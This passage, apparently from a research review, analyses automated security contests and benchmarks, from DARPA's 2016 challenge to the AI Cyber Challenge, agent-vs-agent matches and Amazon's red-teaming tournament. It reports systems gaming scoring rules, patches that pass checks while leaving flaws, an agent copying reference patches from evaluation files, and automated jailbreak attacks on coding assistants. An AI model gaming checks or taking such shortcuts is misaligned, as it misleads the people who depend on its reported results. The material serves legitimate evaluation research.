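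Price and colleagues think that a system should have patched a program only when it detected a successful attack, though such attacks were difficult to detect. One team mostly followed this plan, but its system kept its patches even when the referee reported that they had zero availability, because the team had removed the code for handling such reports at the last minute. Another team's system sometimes withdrew patches that worked perfectly, because an unrelated program was using up the processor on the same machine and making everything look slow.

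The same kind of interference affected Mechanical Phish. After it patched one program in round 39, the measured performance of its other patched programs collapsed, and it withdrew all of those patches. It scored 3,808 points over the next three rounds, whereas an idle machine would have scored 8,700.

### What teams did with their rivals' patches

DARPA shared every patch so that rivals could find and exploit the weak ones. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team's patch had introduced by accident. Several teams had also planted back doors in their patches in case a rival reused them, but the researchers found no team that reused one of these patches.

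Because rivals could inspect their patches, teams had a reason to make them hard to study. One team added a decoy flaw that looked easy to exploit but couldn't be reached during the contest, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that Shellphish's patches included features to obstruct analysis tools, one of which froze the organizers' display. Shellphish considered rivals' patches too dangerous to analyze with its main tools, so it gave them only a quick check. The contest therefore provides little evidence about whether the patches would have survived a determined effort to bypass them.

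Teams could also copy attacks from their network traffic. Shellphish knew a victim might copy an attack but couldn't tell which rivals already had one, so the team attacked as early and as often as possible. Its own system was supposed to study the traffic throughout the contest, but a bug stopped it after 15 rounds.

### Points that didn't measure security

Teams put some of their effort into working around the scoring rule. The organizers wanted patches that corrected a specific flaw, so they penalized extra memory and processor use to discourage general-purpose defenses that only make flaws harder to exploit. But the programs were so small that even a modest patch could look like a large increase. The organizers padded each program with unneeded data and calculations to soften this effect. Several teams noticed that they could remove the padding and use the freed memory and processor time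 for general-purpose defenses. Price and colleagues conclude that an availability penalty can't force teams to write targeted patches for small programs.

Attacking carried no penalty, and a system could try up to ten times per round against each rival's copy of a program. A few teams launched generic attacks whenever they had no real one. One of these teams guessed at the secret data and was right once, but at least twice its system replaced a working attack with a failed guess. Another team's attacks kept the victim's processor busy after they had scored, which could reduce the availability of the victim's other programs. Price and colleagues didn't measure whether this changed any scores.

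DARPA tried to prevent such behavior by keeping the exact performance formula secret. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues argue that secrecy makes sense when people can adjust during a contest, but that here it left the machines without the information they needed to make good decisions about patches. Price and colleagues came to a similar view and now recommend telling competitors what the scoring measures. Most teams also used no traffic filters, because they couldn't predict how much the filters would slow their services. The organizers had expected teams to rely on filters too much.

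Every team set its system's basic strategy before the contest began. A few hours before the start, Shellphish decided to patch every program because it assumed rivals would break about 70 percent of them, roughly the share that teams had crashed in the qualifying round. The actual figure was 24 percent. Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, could withdraw a bad patch, but it could not detect that attacks were rare and change its whole approach, as a human team might have done after an hour.

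None of the systems retrained on the results, so the final can't show whether repeated play would have improved defense. It does show that if a developer had trained systems on this score over thousands of games, leaving programs alone would have been an attractive strategy from the start, as long as attacks remained rare. Better attackers would eventually have made that strategy score poorly. But if a pair of models had both learned to do little, those attackers would never have developed, and the scores would have looked respectable throughout.

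The qualifying round's prepared attacks would have prevented this, because they exposed every program to at least one real attack, whatever the rivals could do. Price and colleagues suggest that using these attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to defend. fuzzyll makes a similar point but still considers the design sound, and attributes the idle machine's high score to how difficult the task was and how immature the systems were. Both explanations can be true, since weak attackers made inactivity safe and the scoring rule rewarded it.

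### Mayhem against human teams

Winning earned Mayhem an invitation to DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest, which began the next day. DARPA (2016) described Mayhem as the first machine invited. LegitBS, which organized the human contest, adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge format so that Mayhem could take part.

Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points against 73,368 for the 14th-place team and 113,555 for the winner, PPP (LegitBS, 2016). Brumley, who also advised PPP, notes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

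Mayhem's 63 percent of the winning score probably makes the gap look smaller than it was. If the scoring matched DARPA's, a large part of every team's total came from programs that nobody broke, and an idle team would have received those points too. The format also suited a machine, with small programs written for an operating system that Mayhem's makers had spent two years preparing for. On the other hand, the human teams were among the best in the world, and Mayhem had just spent half of its previous contest offline. One appearance isn't enough to tell whether Mayhem fell short in skill or in reliability.

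Brumley says PPP's players once suspected that a line of code contained a flaw but couldn't work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem produced a working attack in a fraction of a second. He thinks people have better intuition about where to look and can invent new types of attack, which Mayhem could not do.

Shellphish also had a human team at DEF CON and let Mechanical Phish play alongside it. The system recorded how the players interacted with a program and started its own search from these recordings. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that the machine found more than half of the combined team's total number of flaws this way. The team finished tenth, five places above Mayhem.

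## The AI Cyber Challenge: finding and patching flaws without a live opponent

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, directly rewarded teams for repairing flaws. In the 2016 contest, a machine could score well by leaving flaws unpatched. Forty-two teams competed in the 2024 semifinal, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

Zhang and colleagues studied the code of all seven systems and the organizers' records, and questioned most of the teams. The researchers aren't neutral observers, because several work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system, and others work at Kudu Dynamics, which helped organize the contest. Their explanations of why systems succeeded or failed warrant more caution than the scores, which come from the organizers' database.

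The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The 48 scored challenges used real open-source projects written in C or Java, including the network analyzer Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. The organizers planted 63 flaws across these projects, most of them written by hand so that a model couldn't recall the repair from its training data.

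### How teams earned points

Sixteen of the challenges imitated a new software release, and the systems had 12 hours to search all of its code. The other 32 imitated a newly merged change, and the systems had six hours to find the flaws it introduced. The organizers also sent out 13 warnings like those code-scanning tools produce, five of them false, and asked the systems to judge which were real.

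| Submission | Most points | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 2 | Trigger a flaw reliably |
| Patch | 6 | Remove the flaw and keep the program working |
| Report check | 1 | Judge correctly whether a warning is real |
| Bundle | 7 | State which proof, patch and warning concern the same flaw |

A patch earned three times as many points as a proof because it saves developers more work. A wrong bundle wastes their time, so it lost as many points as a correct one would have earned.

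Proofs, patches and report checks lost value with time, down to half at the deadline:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time left / (2 × total time))

If a system submits a proof and a patch three hours into a 12-hour challenge, nine hours remain, so each earns 87.5 percent of its maximum, or 1.75 points for the proof and 5.25 for the patch. A bundle that links the two correctly adds half their sum, 3.5 points, for a total of 10.5.

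The organizers then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy term, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

At 50 percent accuracy, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.9375, which reduces the system's 10.5 points by about 6 percent, to 9.84. At 40 percent accuracy, the score falls by 13 percent, to 9.14. At 90 percent, it falls by 0.01 percent.

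Under this rule, a few wrong guesses lower a team's score only slightly. The system in the example made three accurate submissions. If it had also submitted three useless patches, its accuracy would have fallen to 50 percent and it would have lost about two thirds of a point, far less than a working patch earns. The organizers wanted teams to experiment, and the penalty grows quickly only when wrong submissions outnumber right ones.

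The penalty was also more lenient than the 2016 scoring toward patches that broke the software. A patch that stopped the flaw but failed the program's functional tests was left out of the accuracy calculation. The organizers reasoned that a system might not have access to every test and that a project's own testing would catch the problem.

### The standings

| Team | Score | Points lost to the accuracy penalty | Patches counted | Patch accuracy |
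|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 63 | 31.7% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | 3 | 33.3% |

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin largely because its system, Atlantis, kept running. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Atlantis built most of its lead from then on. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug's system had the second-highest score for proofs, but a bug in the code that submitted its patches left it with almost no points for repairs.

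These teams could have earned many of the points they missed by using simple tools. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until one causes a failure, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They estimate that a system reliably applying such basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

When their systems were running, the finalists together found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow a complicated format. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to language models. Fuzzing Brain's system, which added only language models to plain fuzzing, found several of these flaws.

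The accuracy penalty decided second place. Without it, Theori would have had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0. The penalty cost Theori 16.3 points and Trail of Bits 0.6, so Theori finished third and received $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

### Reconciling the counts, and the cost

At the announcement in August 2025, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put the number of planted flaws at 70. The seven systems together had found 54 (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). The contest's administrator later determined that only 63 flaws had been planted, which raises the rates to 86 and 68 percent. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected figures but in one place describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found, when it is the share of all planted flaws. The systems patched 80 percent of the flaws they found.

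These totals combine the work of seven systems. The best single system, Atlantis, produced 31 accurate patches. The semifinal rates were much lower, at 37 percent of flaws found and 25 percent patched. But the organizers changed the tasks and relaxed the computing limits between rounds, so better systems explain only part of the improvement.

Sources also differ on the number of real flaws, meaning those nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports 27 candidates, all of which engineers reproduced while preparing reports for the software's maintainers. The totals probably grew as people examined more of the contest's data.

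But a reproducible failure isn't always a security flaw. Woeste explains that maintainers had already fixed some of the 27 and that others fell outside what a project tries to protect against. One project tells its users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so a document that causes one doesn't count as a flaw there.

DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task. The slides define a task as a successful proof, patch, report check or bundle, and put total spending at $359,000. That implies about 2,360 successes, four times the 590 submissions that Zhang and colleagues count after removing duplicates, so the $152 figure probably includes many duplicates. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, or roughly $3,300 for each accurate patch, including the cost of searching for flaws.

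### What the released systems have done since

All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven "largely unusable outside their original teams" because each depended on cloud infrastructure that disappeared after the contest. The researchers built a common framework, also called OSS-CRS, to run such systems elsewhere. Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation had adopted the framework.

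The teams have kept finding real flaws. According to Woeste, FuzzingBrain has found 62 in 26 projects; maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 in 16 projects using OSS-CRS, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed. The 42-b3yond-6ug team has found 12 in or around the Linux kernel and ten in other programs. These results are good evidence that the systems can find flaws outside a contest, but weaker evidence that they can repair them, because Woeste doesn't separate the systems' fixes from the maintainers'.

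### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested patching separately from the contest. They gave two AI agents a working proof and a crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws. One was Claude Code, a general coding agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent specialized in security repairs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Automatic checks tested whether the repaired program could be built, whether the proof still worked, and whether the program passed its functional tests. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed.

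Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 flaws, but reviewers judged the patches for 20 of those flaws (37.7 percent) to be wrong. For MultiRetrieval, they judged 26 of 57 (45.6 percent) to be wrong. Claude Code's patches cost $119.53 in model fees. Reviewing both agents' patches took two person-weeks, far more effort than producing them.

The finalists' patch accuracy, which ranged from 23.3 to 100 percent, depended partly on how many duplicates they submitted. If two patches repaired the same flaw, the organizers credited one and counted the other as inaccurate, even if it was a perfect repair. Zhang and colleagues trace the low figures for Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, probably because their systems generated many patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Shellphish scored 100 percent, but on only 11 patches. The organizers also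 reviewed patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes Team Atlanta's patching system.

The more accurate systems tended to check their patches more thoroughly before submitting them. Some tested each patch against several proofs, and some asked a language model to criticize it. Shellphish also ran a fuzzer on the repaired program for five minutes. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) classes the company's own system, Shellphish's and Team Atlanta's as conservative because they never submitted a patch without a proof. All three had accuracy near or above 80 percent. Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, the three teams whose systems could submit patches without proofs, had the lowest accuracy. Seven systems are too few to show which of these practices led to higher accuracy.

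### How a passing patch can be wrong

Team Atlanta repeated the test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of newer models and agents. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the team reviewed all 630 results by hand and found 145 patches that passed every automatic check but were wrong. The team sorted these patches by type of error and counted some under more than one type.

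The most common error, with 55 entries, was a patch that stopped the crash but changed what the program does. In the earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, one repair to an image library produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures, which the functional tests didn't check. Such a mistake makes the program worse for users but doesn't help an attacker.

Another 38 entries were patches that treated only the symptom. A program often crashes far from the code that caused the problem, so an agent that reads only the crash report may add a check where the crash occurred. Several agents, for example, stopped an endless loop by limiting its repetitions without correcting the reason it never ended. The original defect remains and may cause failures in other ways.

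In 28 entries, the agent found the right defect but its check was too weak or missed a case. In 15 more, the agent misunderstood what the program can trust, for example by relying on the length given in a packet. In another 15, it chose the wrong kind of protection, such as restricting a dangerous feature that it should have switched off. The reviewers disagreed about the remaining four, so even experts sometimes have no clear answer for an automatic judge to match.

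### Patch quality in 2026

Newer models write better patches, but many that pass the tests are still wrong. In Team Atlanta's test, the best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in 2025. About 20 percent of their passing patches were wrong, as were about 40 percent of the weakest combination's. The improvement since 2025 may be larger than it looks, because the 2025 result combines three runs for each flaw, while the newer agents had only one.

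Comparing patches helps somewhat. When a model chose among several agents' passing patches for the same flaw, the patches it chose almost always matched or beat the best single agent's. Using more than three candidates gave no reliable benefit. Team Atlanta suggests that a shallow repair is easier to recognize next to a good one.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured progress differently, using 112 past bugs for which the developers had written a new test along with their repair. One bug made a function in the PHP programming language crash on certain mixtures of numbers and other values. The developers' repair stops the crash and still accepts legitimate mixtures. A cruder repair that rejects them would also stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but it would fail the new one.

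| Model | Patches that stop the proof | Patches that pass the developers' new test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

Of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the proof, 32.7 percent failed the developers' test. Some of these may be acceptable repairs that differ from the developers' design, so the test is stricter than a check for security alone. The projects' older tests did little to distinguish good patches from bad, since about 95 percent of all patches passed them.

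This matters because developers increasingly use successful repairs as training data or as a source of reward. If a patch can earn the reward just by stopping the proof, about a third of the rewarded patches from a model like Opus 4.7 would fail the developers' test. Le and colleagues warn that each false success trains the model to write more shallow patches. A defender's training would then encourage the reward hacking it is supposed to avoid.

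Le and colleagues had to fix flaws in their test setup before running their main experiments. In one case, an agent with overly broad permissions found the developers' patch among the evaluation files and copied it. In another, an agent wrote a correct repair but was marked as failing because it also edited a test file that the evaluation needed to change. Training with the same flaws would have rewarded copying and penalized correct repairs.

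### The contest systems on harder flaws

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) retested the top three contest systems with 2026 models. Their 213 tasks are deliberately difficult because the code that needs repair never appears in the crash report. They also moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code, which prevents agents from reciting a known repair. Such recitation appears to be common, since about a quarter of agents' patches for an older set of public flaws were very similar to the developers' own.

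To check a patch, Shen and colleagues first ran the patched program on the input that originally proved the flaw. They then tried other inputs that trigger the same flaw, which they generated by fuzzing the unpatched program. Finally, they ran the project's tests and compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly patched version.

| System | Stops the original proof | Stops related inputs too | Also keeps the program working |
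|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Across all 11 systems in the study, a test that used only the original proof would have overstated success by a factor of 1.83. It would also have ranked some systems incorrectly. One agent ranked fourth at stopping the original proof but eighth once Shen and colleagues applied every check. Spending up to five times as much per task barely helped, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by any system.

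The contest systems did worse than general coding agents that used the same models. Buttercup and RoboDuck ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as Codex did, and Atlantis had a larger budget than any of the others. Shen and colleagues think the contest systems did worse partly because their designs made up for the weaknesses of earlier models. For example, one of Atlantis's components can change only one function at a time. Other specialized systems have improved since the contest. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) presents Kumushi, which uses evidence from running the program to direct the model toward the source of a flaw. On 178 flaws, Kumushi clearly beat earlier specialized systems but only matched a leading commercial coding agent.

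Because the PatchBench tasks are unusually hard, agents probably fail less often on ordinary flaws. The comparison of outputs could also reject a good repair that behaves differently from the reference, but this doesn't seem to have happened often. Shen and colleagues examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, and none properly fixed its flaw. About 7 percent of the Codex and Atlantis patches that passed every check still left part of the problem in place.

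### Testing each patch against every team's proofs

In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself, which disadvantaged teams that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organizers looked for weak patches by testing each one against the proofs from all seven teams, plus some of their own. A patch had to stop every proof of the flaw it claimed to fix. The rules did not penalize duplicate proofs, since a second way to trigger a flaw makes a useful test.

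Testing a patch against other teams' proofs resembles training a defender against a population of attackers. A team that tests a patch only against its own proof may learn to block just that one input, so the other teams' proofs act as held-out attackers. In PatchBench, the related inputs defeated about a sixth of the Codex patches that had stopped the original proof, which suggests how much such tests can reveal.

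Some patches in the final did generalize in this way. The organizers had planted the same mistake at five places in one long function of shadowsocks-libev, a networking program. Three systems repaired places for which they had no proof, apparently because they recognized the mistake and corrected it throughout.

There were still only seven teams, and nearly all of their systems relied on similar fuzzing methods, so their proofs may have missed the same problems. The teams also wrote their proofs to break the original program, without having seen the patches. A second proof of a known flaw earned no extra points, even if it defeated a rival's patch.

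A real attacker can often study a published patch and look for a way around it, as rivals could in the 2016 contest. Nobody did so in the AI Cyber Challenge, and Zhang and colleagues suggest having systems attack each other's patches in future contests. The related inputs in PatchBench don't test for this, because they too come from a search of the unrepaired program. The failure rates in both cases are therefore likely to be lower than they would be against an adaptive attacker.

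## Contests with language models on both sides

Matches between AI agents restore the live opponent that the AI Cyber Challenge lacked. Balassone and colleagues ran their 23 matches on Hack The Box, an online platform for hacking practice, with copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides. Each team had a defending agent with full administrator access to the team's own Linux machine and an attacking agent that was given only the network address of the other team's machine.

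Each match had two teams, so there were 46 attempts at each role. Attackers got into the other team's machine in 13 of them (28.3 percent), and defenders repaired at least one flaw in 25 (54.3 percent). If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

Defenders did much worse by stricter standards. Eleven (23.9 percent) repaired a flaw and kept their services fully available for the whole match, and only seven (15.2 percent) also kept the other team out. Neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

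### Who is ahead depends on the definition

Repairing a flaw and breaking into a machine aren't equivalent tasks. A defender gets credit for one repair even if it leaves another way in, while an attacker gets credit only if its attack works. The strictest standard, by contrast, can be too hard on defenders. Eleven times, a defender failed it for never making a repair, even though its machine ran perfectly and nobody got in.

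| A defender succeeds if | Share of 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | 71.7% |
| It repairs at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Nobody breaks in and the service stays fully available | 39.1% |
| It repairs a flaw and the service stays fully available | 23.9% |
| It meets all of these conditions | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues report the three defense rates that require a repair, and the other two can be calculated from their match-by-match results. The attackers' rate is 28.3 percent in every comparison, so defense can come out far ahead of attack or well behind it in the same matches, depending on which defense rate is used.

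The owner of a service would probably care most about the middle row, but a defender can do well on that measure just because its opponent was weak. Requiring a repair is meant to separate skill from luck. It doesn't clearly do so here, because attackers got into eight of the 25 machines with a repair (32 percent) and five of the 21 without one (24 percent). Some of the break-ins on repaired machines may have happened before the repair or through a different flaw. Flaws that are easy for a defender to find may also be easy for an attacker to find.

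Teams that made a repair were more likely to lose some availability (14 of 25) than teams that did not (seven of 21). The defending agents often changed remote-login settings and other parts of the system that had nothing wrong with them. In one match, a team that found and repaired a flaw scored 171 points and lost to a team that scored 200 without finding a flaw, making a repair or breaking in. The idle machine in the 2016 contest would have done well for the same reason.

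Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and in nine of those both teams had full availability and captured no flags. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags. In two of those, however, each team captured one flag and availability decided the result, so flags decided only one match.

### What 23 matches can support

The attackers' rate was 4.3 percentage points higher than the rate for repairs with full availability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.6 points in favor of defense to 22.3 in favor of attack. Balassone and colleagues describe this as "near-parity", but the results don't show that attack and defense are equally strong, because a large advantage for either side would also fit the data.

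The interval may even be too narrow, because Balassone and colleagues treat the 46 attempts as independent, which they call a cautious choice. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams made a repair or neither did, probably because some machines were much harder than others. Two attempts on the same machine therefore provide less information than two attempts on different machines.

People also had to help the agents, steering attackers away from a connection tool they used badly and redirecting defenders that were working on the wrong things. Hack The Box closed this part of its platform in June 2025, which ended the experiment at 23 matches. Every match used the same 2025 model, so the rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

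Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the matches, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it. Their point about definitions still holds because anyone can check it against the match results, but their broader argument that AI doesn't inherently favor attackers needs more evidence than the paper provides.

### Matches between different models

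Alias Robotics also staged matches between different models for *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. The company built all ten machines and one of the competing models, alias1, and employs everyone who wrote the paper. Each match lasted 20 minutes, again with one attacking and one defending agent per team.

| Opponent | Won by alias1 | Tied | Lost by alias1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
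| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

These results can't rank the models because there was only one match per machine. Match records show few successful attacks and many services that stopped working properly, so the ties don't indicate strong defense. Neither side seems to have been good enough to take advantage of the other's failures.

In a separate comparison of complete agent systems on two very easy machines, the company reports that its system scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best. That figure uses its system's best scores from four match-ups, whereas each rival had only one match-up. The average shares of points are a fairer measure and imply a much smaller lead, with the company's system taking about 57 percent of the points against both Claude Code and Codex.

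### Guided and unguided teams

In another *Cybersecurity AI* paper, the same group (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether game theory could help such teams. Their program turns an agent's activity log into a map of possible attack routes, then calculates equilibrium strategies for an attacker and a defender on that map. A language model summarizes the result as advice for the agents.

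Every team used alias1, and the two machines, Cowsay and Pingpong, were again very easy. The table shows how often each kind of guided team beat or lost to an unguided one. The remaining matches were ties.

| Who received guidance | Cowsay: won / lost | Pingpong: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 23.8% |
| Defender only | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25.0% / 15.0% |
| Both, with separate maps | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% |
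| Both, with a shared map | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% |

Teams that guided only their attacker lost slightly more often than they won. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that the advice fixed the attacker on routes that were no longer open, which would be a serious weakness against an opponent who adapts. The paper reports 25 matches per pairing, but 25 matches can't produce a rate of one third, and the percentages fit totals of 17 to 22 instead. If there were 21 Cowsay matches, the team with a guided attacker won seven and lost nine.

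The clearest result comes from matches between two guided teams, where teams whose agents shared a map beat teams with separate maps by 55 percent to 15 percent on Cowsay and by 42.9 percent to 14.3 percent on Pingpong. But sharing a map also let each team's attacker and defender see each other's work, so the gain may come from better communication within the team and have little to do with the equilibrium calculation.

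### Attack and repair on the same real systems

BountyBench, a benchmark by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, compares attack and defense without a live opponent. It uses 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. An agent receives a report of a flaw and must either exploit or repair it. An attack counts only if it works on the flawed version and fails on a repaired one. A repair counts if it stops the known attack and the software still passes its tests.

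Two commercial coding agents were much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90 percent of the flaws and exploited 32.5 percent, while Claude Code repaired 87.5 percent and exploited 57.5 percent. Codex CLI refused to proceed on safety grounds 11.2 percent of the time, which probably lowered its attack score. Three agents the researchers built using models from early 2025 were more balanced, repairing 45 to 60 percent and exploiting 40 to 67.5 percent. The apparent advantage of defense thus depends on the agent as well as on the definition of success.

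The repair rates are probably too high, because a patch can stop a known attack without fixing the underlying flaw, as the later tests of AI-written patches showed. BountyBench's main comparison also leaves out the work of finding the flaw. The flaws that agents found themselves were worth $5,855 in total, compared with $47,821 for those they repaired from a report. A defender with a good report is much better off than one that has to search for the flaw during an attack.

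### Repeated tournaments at Amazon

None of these comparisons let a team rebuild its system after losing, and neither did an earlier contest for language models at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security. Teams there first built defenses to stop a model from revealing a secret, then tried to extract the secrets other teams were protecting. Every defense failed at least once, but the defenders had no later round to apply what they had learned.

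*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which five university teams built automatic attackers and five built safer coding assistants. All the defenders started from the same model, which Amazon had made for the contest so that attackers couldn't study a public copy. The teams competed in three tournaments before the finals, the first in January 2025.

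In each tournament, every attacker held 200 scored conversations with every defender, for a total of 5,000. Each conversation had up to five prompts and five replies. The attacker won if the defender wrote insecure Python code or helped with a malicious task such as a cyberattack. Amazon's code scanner, CodeGuru, checked for insecure code, and three security experts voted on whether the defender had helped with a malicious task.

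Teams could use labeled conversations from earlier tournaments to improve their systems before the next one. From the second tournament on, attackers also had 200 unscored conversations with each defender before the scored rounds. Teams couldn't change their systems after this practice, but an attacking system could adjust automatically. Each scored round therefore tested a fixed defender against attackers that might have adapted to it.

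### Scoring variety and usefulness

Sahai and colleagues wanted to prevent attackers from winning by repeating one successful attack, and defenders from winning by refusing everything. They adjusted both sides' success rates:

attacker's score = attack success rate × (diversity / 100)

defender's score = defense success rate × (usefulness / 100)⁴

Usefulness measures how well the defender performs on harmless tasks compared with the original model. It is capped at 100 so that teams couldn't gain points by making the model more capable. The score raises usefulness to the fourth power, so a defender that keeps 90 percent of its usefulness loses about a third of its score. In the first tournament, one defender resisted 87.1 percent of attacks, the second-highest rate, but finished fourth with a score of 27.1 because it kept only 74.7 percent of its usefulness.

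The diversity measure lowered attackers' scores much less. It compares the wording of every pair of successful conversations, including the defender's replies. In most match-ups it was above 90, so attackers lost less than a tenth of their score. The largest reduction came in the third tournament, when a diversity of 60.1 cut one attacker's success rate against one defender from 19 percent to 11.4 percent.

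An attacker could score well on this measure by using one basic method throughout and varying only the wording, so a high score doesn't rule out diversity collapse. Sahai and colleagues acknowledge that comparing words doesn't capture similarity of meaning, but they saw some value in rewarding paraphrases because models can be sensitive to phrasing.

Amazon had to change its usefulness tests as the attacks changed. Several attacking teams turned the harmless questions in those tests into malicious ones. Amazon, in turn, used the attackers' techniques to disguise harmless coding problems, to catch defenders that refused anything resembling an attack. Sahai and colleagues found it hard to keep up and recommend that future contests make the attacking teams responsible for some of this testing.

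### Results by round

The averages below follow from the leaderboards that Sahai and colleagues published. Success rates are before the adjustments for diversity and usefulness.

| | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average defense success | 68.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Average usefulness | 89.8 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| Conversations with insecure code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
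| Conversations with malicious help | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| Best attacker's success rate | 44.2% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Other four attackers' average | 28.0% | 31.5% | 18.8% |

Sahai and colleagues conclude that the defenders became consistently safer with each tournament. The defenders clearly became better at refusing malicious requests, with 70 percent fewer failures in the third tournament than in the first. They also recovered most of the usefulness they had lost, although the tests of usefulness weren't the same each time.

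Insecure code, however, was slightly more common in the third tournament than in the first. Attackers had shifted their effort toward it, so the defenders may have improved even though more attacks succeeded. Sahai and colleagues think this problem is harder because the defender can't solve it by refusing. It has to write a working program and notice subtle mistakes in its own code.

### Did the defenders hold against new attacks?

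By the third tournament, the defenders resisted most attackers well, but not the best one. The top attacker won 58.7 percent of its conversations, the highest rate in any round, while the other four averaged 18.8 percent. One defender lost only 5 percent of its conversations with those four but 65.5 percent with the top attacker. Its average defense success of 82.9 percent was the second highest in the tournament, but that average would overstate its security if the strongest attacker chose to target it.

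Nearly all of the top attacker's wins came from insecure code, and this attacker accounted for about half of the insecure-code conversations in the tournament. A small part of its success came from a technical problem. One defender failed to respond properly in 119 of its 1,000 conversations, and the scoring counted these as losses.

Rankings changed a lot between tournaments. Sahai and colleagues think this was because defenders trained on the attacks that had worked best in the previous round, so a successful attacker lost its advantage in the next one. They describe the defenders as having become resistant to attacks "similar to the ones they saw", which is progress but is narrower than resistance to new attackers. Matches between the third tournament's attackers and the first tournament's defenders would have shown how much of the change came from each side.

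This pattern also gives teams a reason to save their best methods for later, which Sahai and colleagues recognize as a flaw in the format. Bao and colleagues modeled the same incentive in contests between people. The leaderboards are anonymous, so they can't show whether the top attacker in the third tournament had saved a method or invented a new one.

The results also depend on what the judges counted as a successful attack. In the third tournament, CodeGuru's most frequent finding was a failure to release resources such as open files, with 1,221 cases. It also found 1,180 flaws that could let an outsider run commands and 254 missing time limits on network connections. Some of these are poor programming that an attacker could not easily exploit, yet any one of them could make a conversation count as a successful attack. For malicious requests, any code in the reply counted as a successful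 attack, even if the code was harmless.

At least one defending team, from Carnegie Mellon University, used CodeGuru's findings as part of the reward when training its model to correct insecure code. This is sensible preparation for the contest, but it makes reward hacking possible because CodeGuru may miss some flaws.

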